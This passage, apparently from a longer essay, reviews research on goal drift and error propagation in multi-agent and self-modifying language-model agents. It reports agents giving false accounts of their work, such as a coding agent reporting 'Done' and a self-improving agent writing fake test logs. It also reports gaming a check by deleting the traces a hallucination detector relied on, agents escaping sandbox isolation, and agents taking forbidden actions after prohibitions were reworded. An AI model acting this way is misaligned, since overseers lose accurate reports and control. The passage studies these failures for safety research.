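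A second experiment bears more directly on the old worry that a subgoal might replace the goal it serves. The prompt told the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards cutting emissions, and to return to cutting emissions once the firm was large enough. All four models drifted further from the emissions goal when the profit phase was longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens (words or parts of words), though it sometimes kept a few that it should have sold. When the researchers added pressure and asked each agent at the end what its goal was, GPT-4o mini named something other than its assigned goal in a large majority of runs.

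To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues then replaced the first phase with a filler message of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instruction was not the main reason. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with nonsense, drift increased with the number of nonsense replies. This suggests that the agents were copying patterns in their own past behaviour, although most of the correlations behind that explanation were not statistically significant.

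GPT-4o mini's behaviour comes close to a goal switch, since it kept trading for profit after the profit phase had ended and described profit as its goal. But no subprocess caused the change. The experiment also tested only goals given in the prompt, so it doesn't show whether goals in the weights would drift in the same way.

### Drift inherited from another agent

Menon and colleagues repeated the investment experiment with models from 2025. Under the same kind of pressure, all the newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 quarters with only minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted again. The researchers then gave the newer models the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted and asked them to continue it for ten more quarters.

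They scored each quarter by the current portfolio:

drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (A − B) / T

*A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *B* is the money in stocks that fit the opposing goal, and *T* is the total budget. A portfolio with 30 per cent in the right stocks and 70 per cent in the wrong ones scores 0.7. An agent that sells the wrong stocks can return its score to 0.

Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash had resisted the pressure on their own, but after taking over they generally drifted further than GPT-4o mini had. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but pursued it poorly. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently. In a harder version, where the temporary goal lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to 0. Most of the others put new money into the right stocks but failed to sell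 the old ones. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the prompt told agents to use the whole budget, but it looks more like an unfinished correction than a new aim.

The effect also depended on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, the system prompt told agents to put insured patients first, but they faced pressure to put the sickest first. After a takeover in this setting, only Qwen3-235B showed notable lasting drift.

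In another test, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. In these two agents, the record of past behaviour outweighed the goal record, whereas in the warehouse planner a new number in cell 0 takes effect at the next decision. A corrupted instruction might therefore have little effect on such an agent, but restoring the correct instruction might not repair one that has already drifted.

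The newer models in these experiments received a complete record of someone else's decisions as if it were their own past. A parent agent usually gets only a short result from a sub-agent, so it has much less to copy. The experiments are therefore better evidence about one agent taking over another's work than about a parent reading a sub-agent's answer.

### Errors and lost limits between agents

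A short result has a different weakness, which is that the parent often can't tell how good it is. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that combined two versions of a program, passed 225 tests, uploaded the work to the wrong place and reported "Done." A later agent that had only the report would have continued as if the work had been delivered as requested.

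*Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines parent agents that send sub-agents to search the web. A sub-agent's report to its parent may omit failures to retrieve a page, as well as the sources that would justify trusting a correct answer. Delegation did not consistently give more accurate answers than a single agent that did its own searching. Passing on the sub-agent's full record would supply the missing information, but it would also fill the parent's context with the material that delegation was meant to keep out. The parent therefore has to judge its sub-agents by their reports, which is a practical form of the subsystem-alignment problem.

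Errors can spread through several agents. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of other agents that adopted it. In systems where agents work in a chain, that share rose with each step. Agents can also weaken or correct an error that reaches them. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how single agents respond to faulty messages in six kinds of workflow, and used these measurements to predict how far errors would spread. The predicted ranking of conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. How far errors spread therefore depends largely on features of a system that its designers can measure beforehand.

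Prohibitions are also fragile at these handovers. In the experiments of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026), agents that received a prohibition in its original form never took a forbidden action, but rewording it during the handover weakened it. For example, a missing authorisation was reworded as a matter for the next agent's judgement, and an expired exception as a precedent for carrying on. After the most harmful kind of rewording, the prohibition stopped working as a prohibition in 77 per cent of cases, and agents took forbidden actions in 61 per cent.

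*Signed but Not Safe* (2026) notes, in its review of several other studies from the same year, that such losses can happen without an attacker. It proposes listing the user's requirements one by one, signing the list cryptographically and checking the final decision against it. The signature shows that nobody has altered the list, but the check won't catch a requirement that the parent agent left out when it wrote the list.

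These experiments measure false statements and lost limits. They don't test the prediction, from the arguments about daemons, that a sub-agent with its own aim can pass that aim to its parent.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Some language-model agents also change their own code. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that replaces the Gödel machine's requirement of a proof with a test. It starts with one simple coding agent and repeats these steps:

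1. Choose an agent from an archive, favouring those that score well and have few descendants.
2. Have it read the logs of its own test results and propose an improvement to itself.
3. Have it write the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

The agent can change its tools, its prompts and the order of its steps, all of which are in its Python code. It cannot change the weights of the language model it uses or the loop that chooses agents and keeps the archive.

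After 80 rounds, the best agent's success rate had risen from 20 to 50 per cent on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, and from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a routine that tries a problem several times and picks the best attempt. Most of the gain seems to be real, because it carried over to models that the search had not used. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench problems and the improved one solved 59.5 per cent.

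The fourth step discards agents that have broken themselves, so crashes offer as little protection here as in the earlier example of breeding from the surviving planner copies.

An agent can be misled by its own output when that output becomes part of its context. Sakana AI, one of the organisations that developed the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent sometimes wrote a fake log of successful tests without running any. The log then entered its context, and the agent went on as if its code had passed. The agent had a false belief about its work, but its goal had not changed.

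Zhang and colleagues tried to remove this fault by having the system improve its score on an automatic check for signs of invented results in the agents' output. One version invented fewer results and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another got a perfect score after only two changes but still had the original fault. It had removed the traces that the check relied on, although it had been instructed not to.

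This change was corruption through the score, as when the evolved program deleted the correct answers, and it made the version more likely to produce descendants. It did not alter the model's weights or the rule for choosing agents, so it was not a goal switch. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and they report that this kind of cheating was more common when the code was visible. They found the change by reading the archive, which records every edit.

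Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a time limit and reported no harmful behaviour. In 2026, however, other AI agents being tested left the isolation their developers had set up. Those incidents are evidence about how reliable isolation is, but they do not show that a subprocess changed a parent agent's goal.

Later systems have fewer fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version of their system could rewrite its training script and so update the language model itself. A candidate change could then alter the part of the goal stored in the weights, which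 no sub-agent's answer can do today.
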